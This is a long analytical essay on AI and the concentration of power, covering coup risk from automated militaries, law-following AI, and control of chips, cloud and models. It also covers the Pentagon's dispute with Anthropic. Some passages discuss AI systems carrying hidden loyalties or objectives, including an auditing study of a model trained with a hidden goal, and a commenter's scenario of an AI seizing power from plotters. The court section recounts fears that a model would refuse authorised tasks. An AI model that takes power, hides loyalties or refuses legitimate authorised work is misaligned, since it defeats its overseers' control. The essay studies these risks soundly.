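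Köbis's participants had only a few cents at stake, while soldiers who refuse to take part in a coup may face prison or death, so far more of the soldiers would probably obey. The result supports the narrower claim that developers can't assume a model will refuse where a person would unless they have trained and tested it for that situation.

### What armies are automating now

Armies are automating for reasons unrelated to coups. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), and they let soldiers attack from a distance. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters.

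Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a Pentagon memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The US Army is setting up its own command for autonomous systems. It wants to field several kinds by fiscal year 2028, including artillery, combat vehicles and machines that clear minefields, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026).

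It is unclear how much say Congress will have. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new command of this kind by statute. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may require legislation. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't pass a law, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

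None of this removes the people whose cooperation a plotter would need. Human pilots still fly most of the drones in Ukraine, and the US Army is adding drone and robotics specialists to its units. The new command's stated mission is mainly to build and supply unmanned systems, but that would give one headquarters more influence over how those systems work, including whose orders they accept. Forethought notes that today's military AI is designed to follow instructions, while human operators are responsible for obeying the law. If an army removes the operators and changes nothing else, it loses the people responsible for refusing illegal orders.

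### Could a ruler do without people?

Robots need electricity, ammunition, spare parts and software updates. Technicians could strike, and a few could do a lot of damage. Forethought argues that AI would eventually do this work too, and cites an estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could fall from about $18 an hour to under $1. Until then, maintenance workers are probably a better check on a long dictatorship than on a coup, which may be over before anything breaks down.

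Parliaments, courts, rival companies and foreign governments would also have AI, and could use it to uncover plots and secure the army's systems against hackers. Forethought accepts that the danger is much greater if one AI project is far ahead of the rest. But AI advice as good as the president's would not help a parliament much if the president controlled all the armed robots.

In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it, because they can't easily use humans to control it at the same time. An AI with goals of its own could then take power from them. This risk should discourage careful plotters, but reckless ones might go ahead and leave everyone worse off.

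### Machines that obey the law

Developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. It calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". Like the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who treats the law only as a list of penalties, a henchman would break the law whenever it expected the benefits to its boss to outweigh the risks. Unlike human officials, AI agents also don't have to fear being jailed or sued themselves.

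The article gives the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine from a prisoner who was rude to a guard, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States today, the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI warden forged the note, there would be no human warden to sue, and the staff who withheld the medicine would have been deceived. In states where the government itself is immune, the prisoner would get nothing for the same injury.

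O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to place duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. Only systems shown to follow the law rigorously could then hold sensitive government roles, much as a criminal record can keep people out of the FBI. Earlier proposals assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into code, whereas current models can read statutes and court decisions. In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), Hernandez Delgado looks to Spanish law for a precedent for duties without personhood. The idea is still at an early stage. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) is not intended as a statement of consensus.

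The proposal for law-following AI addresses the right problem, because a refusal by every copy of a model would stop far more than a refusal by one officer. But a model that follows the law in tests may behave differently in a real crisis, and anyone who controls its training can remove the restraint. Law-following AI therefore needs other safeguards.

### Several keys, audits and shared access

Forethought suggests that no single person should control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Junior officers could each command a small group of them, so that a general would still have to persuade those officers. Alternatively, large groups of weapons could require approval from several officials before acting, and a court might also have a veto. If three officials had to approve and each independently had a 0.5 probability of accepting an unlawful order, the order would be approved one time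 in eight. But the rule would barely constrain a president who had appointed three loyalists. Extra approvals would also slow the response to an attack, so armies will want an emergency override, which a plotter would try to trigger.

Suppliers could write similar limits into their contracts, although governments may resist. Forethought also recommends that armies use AI from several independent projects, so that hidden loyalties in one company's AI couldn't spread to every weapon.

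Auditors could look for such loyalties before anyone deploys a system. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. This supports Forethought's demand that auditors get full access, including to the training code. However, the hidden goal was much simpler than loyalty to a person. If one company were far ahead of the others, outside auditors might lack the skill to find hidden loyalties in its systems, and the AI it used for its own audits might share the same loyalty.

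Wide access to capable systems would make it harder for a few people to gain an overwhelming advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls for frontier AI to remain available to many parties, within and across countries. It adds that agreements to share power may be feasible only before AI progress speeds up sharply, perhaps because until then the likely winners won't know who they are.

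Some capabilities are too dangerous to publish, since a system that helps a parliament understand a new weapon could also help a terrorist build it. Forethought proposes making political strategy tools widely available, giving the strongest hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems, and having several government bodies oversee military tools. This seems sensible, but someone has to decide which category a system belongs in, and a government that wanted exclusive access could label every system a military secret.

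### Who decides what is lawful?

A law-following machine also needs a way to settle disputes about what the law allows. The legality of Nixon's order to dismiss Cox was disputed. Bork, a legal scholar, carried it out, and a federal judge ruled the next month that the dismissal had been illegal. A machine that had to act that evening could have classified the order as legal or illegal. Richardson resigned partly because he had promised the Senate that he would protect Cox's independence, and a machine designed only to follow the law might not have taken that promise into account.

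Forethought considers three ways for AI systems to handle cases where their rules are unclear, and finds a danger in each. If the systems follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, the writers gain enormous power, especially if nobody else knew what they intended. If the systems defer to a court or committee, its members could stage a coup by issuing absurd rulings that human soldiers would ignore. And if the systems interpret the text themselves, a clever lawyer may find a loophole that a human officer would have rejected. Forethought mainly advises testing the rules and the models on a huge number of strange cases before anyone relies on them.

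Machines could also refuse to act when courts and the president disagree. That would protect the existing order during a coup, but it could paralyse a government during an invasion. A president could also create a legal dispute to keep the machines from defending parliament. A narrower rule might work better. Forethought tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens at home, and that only human soldiers should deal with a domestic uprising. A machine could follow this rule without judging who was right about the constitution, although it would have to tell citizens from foreign invaders.

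AI systems that always obeyed the law could still carry out repression that is legal. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff, and cheap AI would let them investigate every tax return and prosecute every minor offence. A ruler could target opponents with these investigations and prosecutions, and it might be hard to prove in court that they had been singled out. A ruler who controls the legislature could also pass a law banning opposition rallies. Some police officers would refuse to break up a rally, but law-following AI systems would enforce the ban unless a higher law forbade it.

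## Who controls chips, data centres and models

An army or ministry that replaces people with AI comes to depend on the company that supplies the AI, which in turn depends on its own suppliers. OpenAI rents most of its computing power from cloud companies. Those companies fill their data centres with chips that Nvidia designs and a Taiwanese company makes, using machines from the Netherlands. At several stages of this supply chain, one or two companies do most of the business, and their customers would struggle to replace them.

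### From machines to chips

The most advanced chips have features so small that factories need extreme ultraviolet light to print them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells machines that do this. Nikon and Canon in Japan sell printing machines for less advanced chips, and several American and Japanese firms make equipment for other steps, such as etching. ASML is probably the tightest chokepoint in the chip supply chain, because a customer who lost access to its machines could not buy equivalent ones elsewhere.

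Most companies that design AI chips have them made at a foundry, a factory that makes chips for others. TSMC, which has most of its factories in Taiwan, took 70.4% of foundry revenue in the last quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). Samsung, in South Korea, had 7.1% and China's SMIC had 5.2%. The market research firm Counterpoint Research, which counts slightly differently, put TSMC at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 73% in each of the previous two quarters.

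Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have only 44% of the market in 2026. IDC defines the market much more broadly, to include companies such as Intel that make chips they design themselves. None of these figures measures TSMC's share of AI chips, which is above 75% because TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones designed outside China.

Nvidia, in California, leads in chip design, but Google also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Google's TPUs came to almost 4 million "H100 equivalents", about a fifth of the world's AI computing power. A chip that can perform 2.3 times as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3 H100 equivalents. That leaves at most four-fifths of the total for Nvidia, and less once the chips of AMD, Amazon and Huawei are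 subtracted. Investors often put Nvidia's share of AI chips higher, at around 90%, presumably because they count only chips that anyone can buy, and Google used to keep its TPUs for itself and its cloud customers.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. Their factories also make memory for phones and computers, which are getting more expensive because AI orders now take up so much of the capacity. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders account for about half of available memory capacity, according to IDC figures in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026, and shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533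 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

AI spending may mean that people who have never used a chatbot can no longer afford a new phone. No company intended this, so it shows how far the effects of AI spending reach but is little evidence that anyone controls phone buyers.

### Data centres and the companies that rent them

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about 25%. All Chinese companies combined had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad. China's largest sites are also much smaller than America's. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

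These are rough estimates, pieced together from company accounts, analysts' reports and news stories. Most of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central figure. The ownership figures also don't show where the chips are, since American companies often build data centres abroad. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found specialised AI data centres in just over 30 countries, so most governments have none on their own territory.

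Many companies that develop AI models don't own the chips they use. The table combines estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with information on chip ownership from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
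| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

Anthropic rents chips from Google, whose Gemini models compete with its own. It has also arranged to rent some from SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok. A supplier that is also a competitor might one day prefer to keep its chips for itself, although for now it earns a lot of money by renting them out.

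The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, roughly 30% of the world total. Other cloud customers use part of the rest. Google and Meta also need computing power for the systems that choose the content and advertisements people see, so two of the largest owners of AI infrastructure are among the companies with the most control over attention.

### Models and applications

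OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the strongest public models, but their market shares are harder to establish. In December 2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it benefits if Anthropic appears to be winning. The estimate also leaves out consumers, among whom OpenAI's ChatGPT is far ahead. Menlo's figures are decent evidence that these three developers receive most of what companies spend on language models, but poor evidence of how the three rank.

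Thousands of companies sell applications that run on these models, such as coding tools and tutoring programs. Market share for applications as a whole isn't meaningful, because coding tools don't compete with tutoring programs. A new company can start with little capital, but it has to reach users whom larger companies already have. Google puts AI summaries at the top of its search results, and Microsoft builds its Copilot assistant into Windows and Office. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes how a company that owns the cloud, the model, the office software and the operating system can also use data from its products to improve later ones.

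### Why so few companies lead

The most obvious reason control is concentrated is the cost of getting started. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has capital costs of about $35 billion. Training a model is also largely a fixed cost, which large developers can spread over more customers. If training costs $1 billion (an invented figure), a developer with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while a developer with 1 million has to recover $1,000. Marciniak adds that the advantage reinforces itself, because computing power leads to better models, which attract customers, whose payments buy more computing power.

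Making chips well takes practice as well as money. Some chips on every wafer (the silicon disc from which a factory cuts them) are defective, and engineers learn to prevent defects by making more chips. Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 to process and holds 50 chips. A factory where 80% of the chips work gets 40 good ones, at $500 each. A rival where only 40% work gets 20, at $1,000 each. Customers prefer the cheaper factory, which then gets more practice. Counterpoint Research says Samsung's chances of winning orders for advanced chips depend on getting more working chips from its newest process.

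Intel and Samsung beat TSMC to market with the newest generation of chips, but TSMC's market share still rose. Both rivals had products with these "2-nanometre" chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's weren't due until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

Shortages help the largest buyers, who can reserve supply years ahead. Nvidia's four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. TSMC has raised prices by more than 5% while running its 3-nanometre lines at full capacity. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) attributes the industry's record revenue partly to a continuing shortage of AI chip capacity.

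Electricity is scarce too. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's computing capacity was 1.9 gigawatts, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. Marciniak cites a report from London that links housing delays to a lack of grid capacity in areas where data centres need the same connections. A start-up that needs a large connection also has to wait, unless it rents from a company that already has one.

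Customers also find it hard to leave. Programmers have been writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, for almost two decades, and much of it needs rewriting before it runs well on other chips. A business that changes cloud provider may have to move its data, rebuild its security and retrain its staff. In an investigation that ended in July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. Some customers no doubt stayed because they were satisfied, but a rate that low suggests switching is difficult.

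Finally, cloud companies and chip makers invest in the developers that buy from them. In *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr called this "circular financing". If a cloud company invests $5 billion in a developer, and the developer spends it renting the cloud company's chips, the cloud company gets the $5 billion back as revenue and keeps its stake in the developer. Such investments total more than $100 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger 'Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales'*. Barr said they were a small part of the large companies' balance sheets but critical for the companies receiving them.

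The terms of these deals can matter as much as the money. Microsoft used to give OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling services based on OpenAI's models. Since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, Microsoft has paid OpenAI none of it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. OpenAI presumably got something in return, so this doesn't show that Microsoft forced the change.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index and its blind spot

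Competition authorities often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares in per cent. If four companies have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10, the index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage market shares. Ten equal companies give 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a monopolist gives 100² = 10,000. Squaring gives large companies more weight, because a market with one giant and many tiny rivals is less competitive than one with several medium-sized companies. American authorities have treated markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated since 2023.

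The foundry market shares that Evertiq reports for the end of 2025 give a concentration index of about 5,075, of which TSMC contributes 4,956. If TSMC's share were IDC's figure of 44%, it would contribute only 1,936. Disputes over whether chip manufacture is too concentrated are therefore partly about what counts as the market.

The index also does not account for shared suppliers. Suppose the ten equal companies are AI developers, eight of them rent all their computing power from one cloud provider, and the other two each use a separate provider. Customers can still choose among ten developers, and the index for developers is still 1,000. But if the shared provider fails, raises prices or refuses service, 80% of the market is affected at once. The index for the cloud providers is 80² + 10² + 10² = 6,600.

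The real cloud market is less concentrated than the one in the example, because OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from several companies, and Google, Meta and SpaceX have their own data centres. Chip manufacturing is more concentrated than in the example, because all five leading developers rely on chips from TSMC, which relies on machines from ASML. Someone unhappy with ChatGPT can switch to Claude or Gemini, but an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan would threaten the supply of new chips for all three.

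Marciniak suggests a better way than market share to judge whether a company's market position gives it power over people. The danger is greatest when people need the service, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions and can't get those decisions reviewed. By this test, a cloud company with a 10% share could have far more power over a hospital that can't move its patient records than one with a 40% share has over customers who can leave within a week.

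### Will the leaders stay ahead?

In *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality*, given at Yale University on 12 November 2026, Barr argued that large companies have an advantage in AI because it depends on data, computing power and constant improvement of the models. According to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*, he said that the leaders' advantage "may prove to be unprecedented". In the scenario he fears, large businesses can afford to keep investing in AI while smaller ones lose market share, and more of the country's income goes to owners and less to workers.

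Barr put workers' share of US national income at 52.8% for April to June 2026, the lowest on record. He accepted that measurement problems explain part of the decline. The decline began in 2001, long before the current AI boom, so AI can't explain most of it. The share fell especially steeply over the past year, which fits his scenario, but one year's change could have many causes.

But Barr also said that competition among AI companies has so far kept access fairly broad, and that smaller businesses could meet many of their needs with less advanced models (The Tribune, *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*). Falling prices support this view. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, a task that costs $9 today would cost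 $1 next year. Technical progress would have lowered costs under a monopoly too, but a monopolist would have kept more of the savings.

The leading companies also face close competition. Epoch AI's estimated ranges for OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's computing power at the end of 2025 overlap so much that either could have had more. Nvidia has a serious rival in Google. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That was double the previous quarter's shipments and about half the computing power of all the TPUs Google had at the end of 2025.

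Such competition can coexist with rising concentration lower in the supply chain, and can even add to it. A TPU order takes business from Nvidia and gives it to TSMC. The five largest owners of computing power increased their combined share during two years of intense competition among model developers. Staying at the frontier is also getting more expensive, even as older capabilities get cheaper. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI thinks the top developers may use a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years, which would leave less for newcomers to rent.

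A financial crash could either concentrate control of AI infrastructure further or spread it more widely. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that the dominant companies could absorb weakened rivals, as happened after railway busts, unless regulators act first. Barr gives this warning some support in his Milan speech on financial stability, where he noted that companies with weaker credit already pay much more to raise money. But Marciniak points out that much of the infrastructure from the telecoms boom of the late 1990s stayed useful after the crash. If bankrupt owners had to sell their data centres cheaply, newcomers could buy them too, although they would benefit for less time because AI chips lose their value faster than buried cables.

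### Do open-weight models spread power?

Some American companies already use Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a report of 20 November by the Republican chairs of two House committees, whose examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Businesses choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs consider the trend a security risk, so they had a reason to emphasise how widespread it is, and a few examples don't establish a market share. Still, some well-known companies that can afford American models have decided they don't always need them.

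Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing power (or somewhat more counting smuggled and rented chips), yet their best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading models. This is probably the best evidence against lasting control of models by a few American companies, because it shows that owning most of the chips has not kept competitors out.

Downloading a model gives its user independence from the developer. When xAI withdrew Grok 3, customers could no longer use that version through its service. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, rewrite their instructions or raise their price. A business can also train its copy further for its own purposes.

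Anyone who uses an open-weight model still needs chips to run it. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 gigabytes of memory and fits on a good laptop. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters and needs about 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so it takes 13 of them just to hold the model. A medium-sized company could buy or rent that many from many suppliers. An application with tens of millions of users might need thousands, which far fewer suppliers could provide.

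Open weights spread control over how a model behaves much more than control over the hardware it runs on. The large American cloud companies host open-weight models alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so a business that replaces an OpenAI model with a Chinese one may still use the same cloud company. It no longer depends on OpenAI but depends on the cloud company as much as before, although it could run the new model elsewhere.

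The developer also decides whether to publish the next version. If Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, their American users could keep using the models they had. Those models would still be fine for sorting customer emails but would soon be out of date for writing software. Other developers could release a replacement only if they had enough computing power to train one.

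## Using control of infrastructure as leverage

A strong market position becomes power over others only when the company, or a government with authority over it, can threaten them with a loss they can't easily avoid. TSMC dominates the manufacture of AI chips, but that alone doesn't let it decide what Nvidia's or Google's customers use them for.

### Hubs, surveillance and chokepoints

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. One such hub is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks built it in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a rival bank's system. Each bank that joined made SWIFT more useful to the next, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

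The banks that created SWIFT wanted cheap, reliable messages, but governments could also use the system against other countries. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. Farrell and Newman call this the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch everyone. In 2012 the European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks, an example of the "chokepoint effect".

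A state may have one of these powers without the other. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could make internet companies on its territory hand over information, but lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries off from the internet. With SWIFT it could do both, as long as its European allies agreed.

Both effects carry over to AI. A cloud company knows who rents its chips and for how long, and a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can usually read what people type into it. Either company can close an account. The owner of the best model can also gain leverage by keeping it for itself, which Farrell and Newman don't discuss. Outsiders never had access, so the owner doesn't have to cut anybody off.

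### What makes a threat work

The target has to depend on the service and be slow to replace it. A rough calculation shows why speed matters so much:

cost of a cut-off = loss per day × days needed to replace the service

Suppose a hospital group would lose $200,000 a day without its cloud provider, and the provider demands an extra $5 million. If moving to another provider takes 90 days, a cut-off would cost $18 million, so the hospitals will probably pay. If they have a backup they can start in two days, a cut-off would cost $400,000 and they can refuse.

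Whoever makes the threat also needs the authority to carry it out. According to Farrell and Newman, a state needs jurisdiction over the hub and an agency with suitable legal powers. A company usually relies on a clause in its contract, since a customer could otherwise sue.

Finally, the threat has to be credible, and cutting off access is expensive for whoever does it. If the hospital's provider cut it off, the provider would lose the hospital's business, and other customers might leave to avoid being cut off too.

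### Cloud services in Israel and The Hague

In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review, and on 25 September it said it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

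By then the unit had moved the recordings. It did so within days of the first article, according to *The Guardian*, and reportedly planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft achieved its narrower aim of no longer hosting the material, but there is no sign that the surveillance stopped. Israel could adapt quickly because stored recordings are fairly easy to copy and several companies sell storage.

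Microsoft learned from journalists that the recordings were on its own machines. It said its review had relied on its business records and had not looked at the customer's content, because of its privacy commitments. Such commitments protect customers from a prying supplier but also make it harder for the supplier to notice abuse.

In the other Microsoft case, a government applied the pressure. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. American companies risk penalties if they provide services to anyone under sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost his Microsoft email account and switched to a Swiss provider.

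Microsoft replied that it had never suspended services to the ICC, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Its reply leaves unclear who disconnected him. Either way, a foreign prosecutor probably lost his email because of an American order, without any action by a Dutch court.

The United States seems to have gained little. The ICC had not withdrawn the warrant by the end of 2025, and that October it decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a European alternative. The episode also worried other European customers, so the main effect may have been to weaken future American leverage over them.

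### Chips and rare earths

American export controls on AI chips are a much larger use of a chokepoint. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The rules also cover many chips made abroad, because the factories use American technology. The stated aim was to keep China from using the chips for its military and surveillance, and officials also spoke of keeping as large a lead as possible.

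Within weeks, Nvidia designed a slower chip for China that fell just under the limits. The Commerce Department tightened the limits to cover that chip a year later, and Nvidia designed another, the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20 too, which led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge. The administration reversed the decision that summer in return for a share of the revenue. Chinese buyers also smuggled chips and rented computing power abroad, and the Chinese government pushed companies to buy from Huawei.

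The controls have probably limited China's hardware more than its models, which are only some months behind the leaders. Nobody knows how far behind they would be without the controls. Chinese companies would surely have bought more chips, but they have also had less money to spend than Google or Microsoft.

China has a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics, because it refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them in response to American tariffs, and within two months some car factories abroad had to pause production. In October it announced much wider controls. Three weeks later Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed a truce in which China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to thousands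 of subsidiaries. The rare-earth controls worked faster than the chip controls, probably because car factories stop when they run out of magnets, while AI developers can keep using the chips they already have.

In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. It is too early to judge their effect, but if the final version covers new open-weight models, it could prevent foreign businesses from getting later releases.

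### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and one of its AI suppliers, Anthropic, each tried to use the other's dependence as leverage. The most detailed account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and a special version for national security work since March 2025. The contract terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

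In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing laws were not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Using the Act would imply that the government needed Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with designating it a risk.

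Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave those that depended on them most six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. This would have been a powerful threat, since Anthropic rents its computing power from Amazon and Google, which both work for the military. But the government's lawyers later told the court that the designation didn't stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

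How quickly each agency could stop using Claude depended on how it used the model. The government's personnel office blocked access the same day, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. The Pentagon missed its own end-of-August deadline. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reported that the Pentagon stopped about eight months after the designation.

Claude was part of Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which summarises a BBC investigation, Maven passed satellite images and drone footage to Claude and other models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare short reports for commanders. The military reportedly also used Claude in operations against Iran, which began the day after Hegseth set the deadline. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University and former defence official,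 said the long delay showed that such systems can be hard to remove once integrated.

Anthropic could not use this dependence as leverage over the Pentagon in the middle of an operation. According to undisputed evidence, the company could not see the military's prompts, alter or shut down a model after delivering it, or enforce its two restrictions technically. A supplier in that position has neither a panopticon nor an immediate chokepoint, but it can refuse to sell the next model and can influence a model's behaviour through training before delivery. A company that serves a model from its own computers has much more control.

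The courts have disagreed about the government's response. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, and that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the defence procurement law, which is about sabotage by an adversary. She noted that just after the designation, Pentagon officials had written that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

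On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a parallel designation under a different law. The majority read this law as requiring no bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the ruling as focusing on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would train Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that they relied partly on Claude's earlier refusal to answer some researchers' questions at another agency. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

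That episode is rather weak evidence about military use, because the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model. The majority's reasoning could also apply to almost any AI company, since developers generally train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it.

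Neither side gave in. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost its Pentagon business. The Pentagon got AI from other companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, so one supplier's refusal did little to limit what the government could do, though it did make the terms of military AI a public issue. Hegseth had told Anthropic at the February meeting that other vendors had never raised its concerns. If the few companies with comparable models had all insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had a much harder choice.

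Some people think AI suppliers shouldn't have that power. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI makes operations uncertain when it keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a fair concern about suppliers who could interfere during a battle. It also fits Lazar's objection to Apple and Google deciding how contact tracing should work, since voters can't remove a chief executive. But a private company's freedom to refuse is also one of the checks on a government that wants to use AI against its own citizens. The government didn't need to punish Anthropic to protect its operations, because it could have bought from another supplier, as it eventually did.

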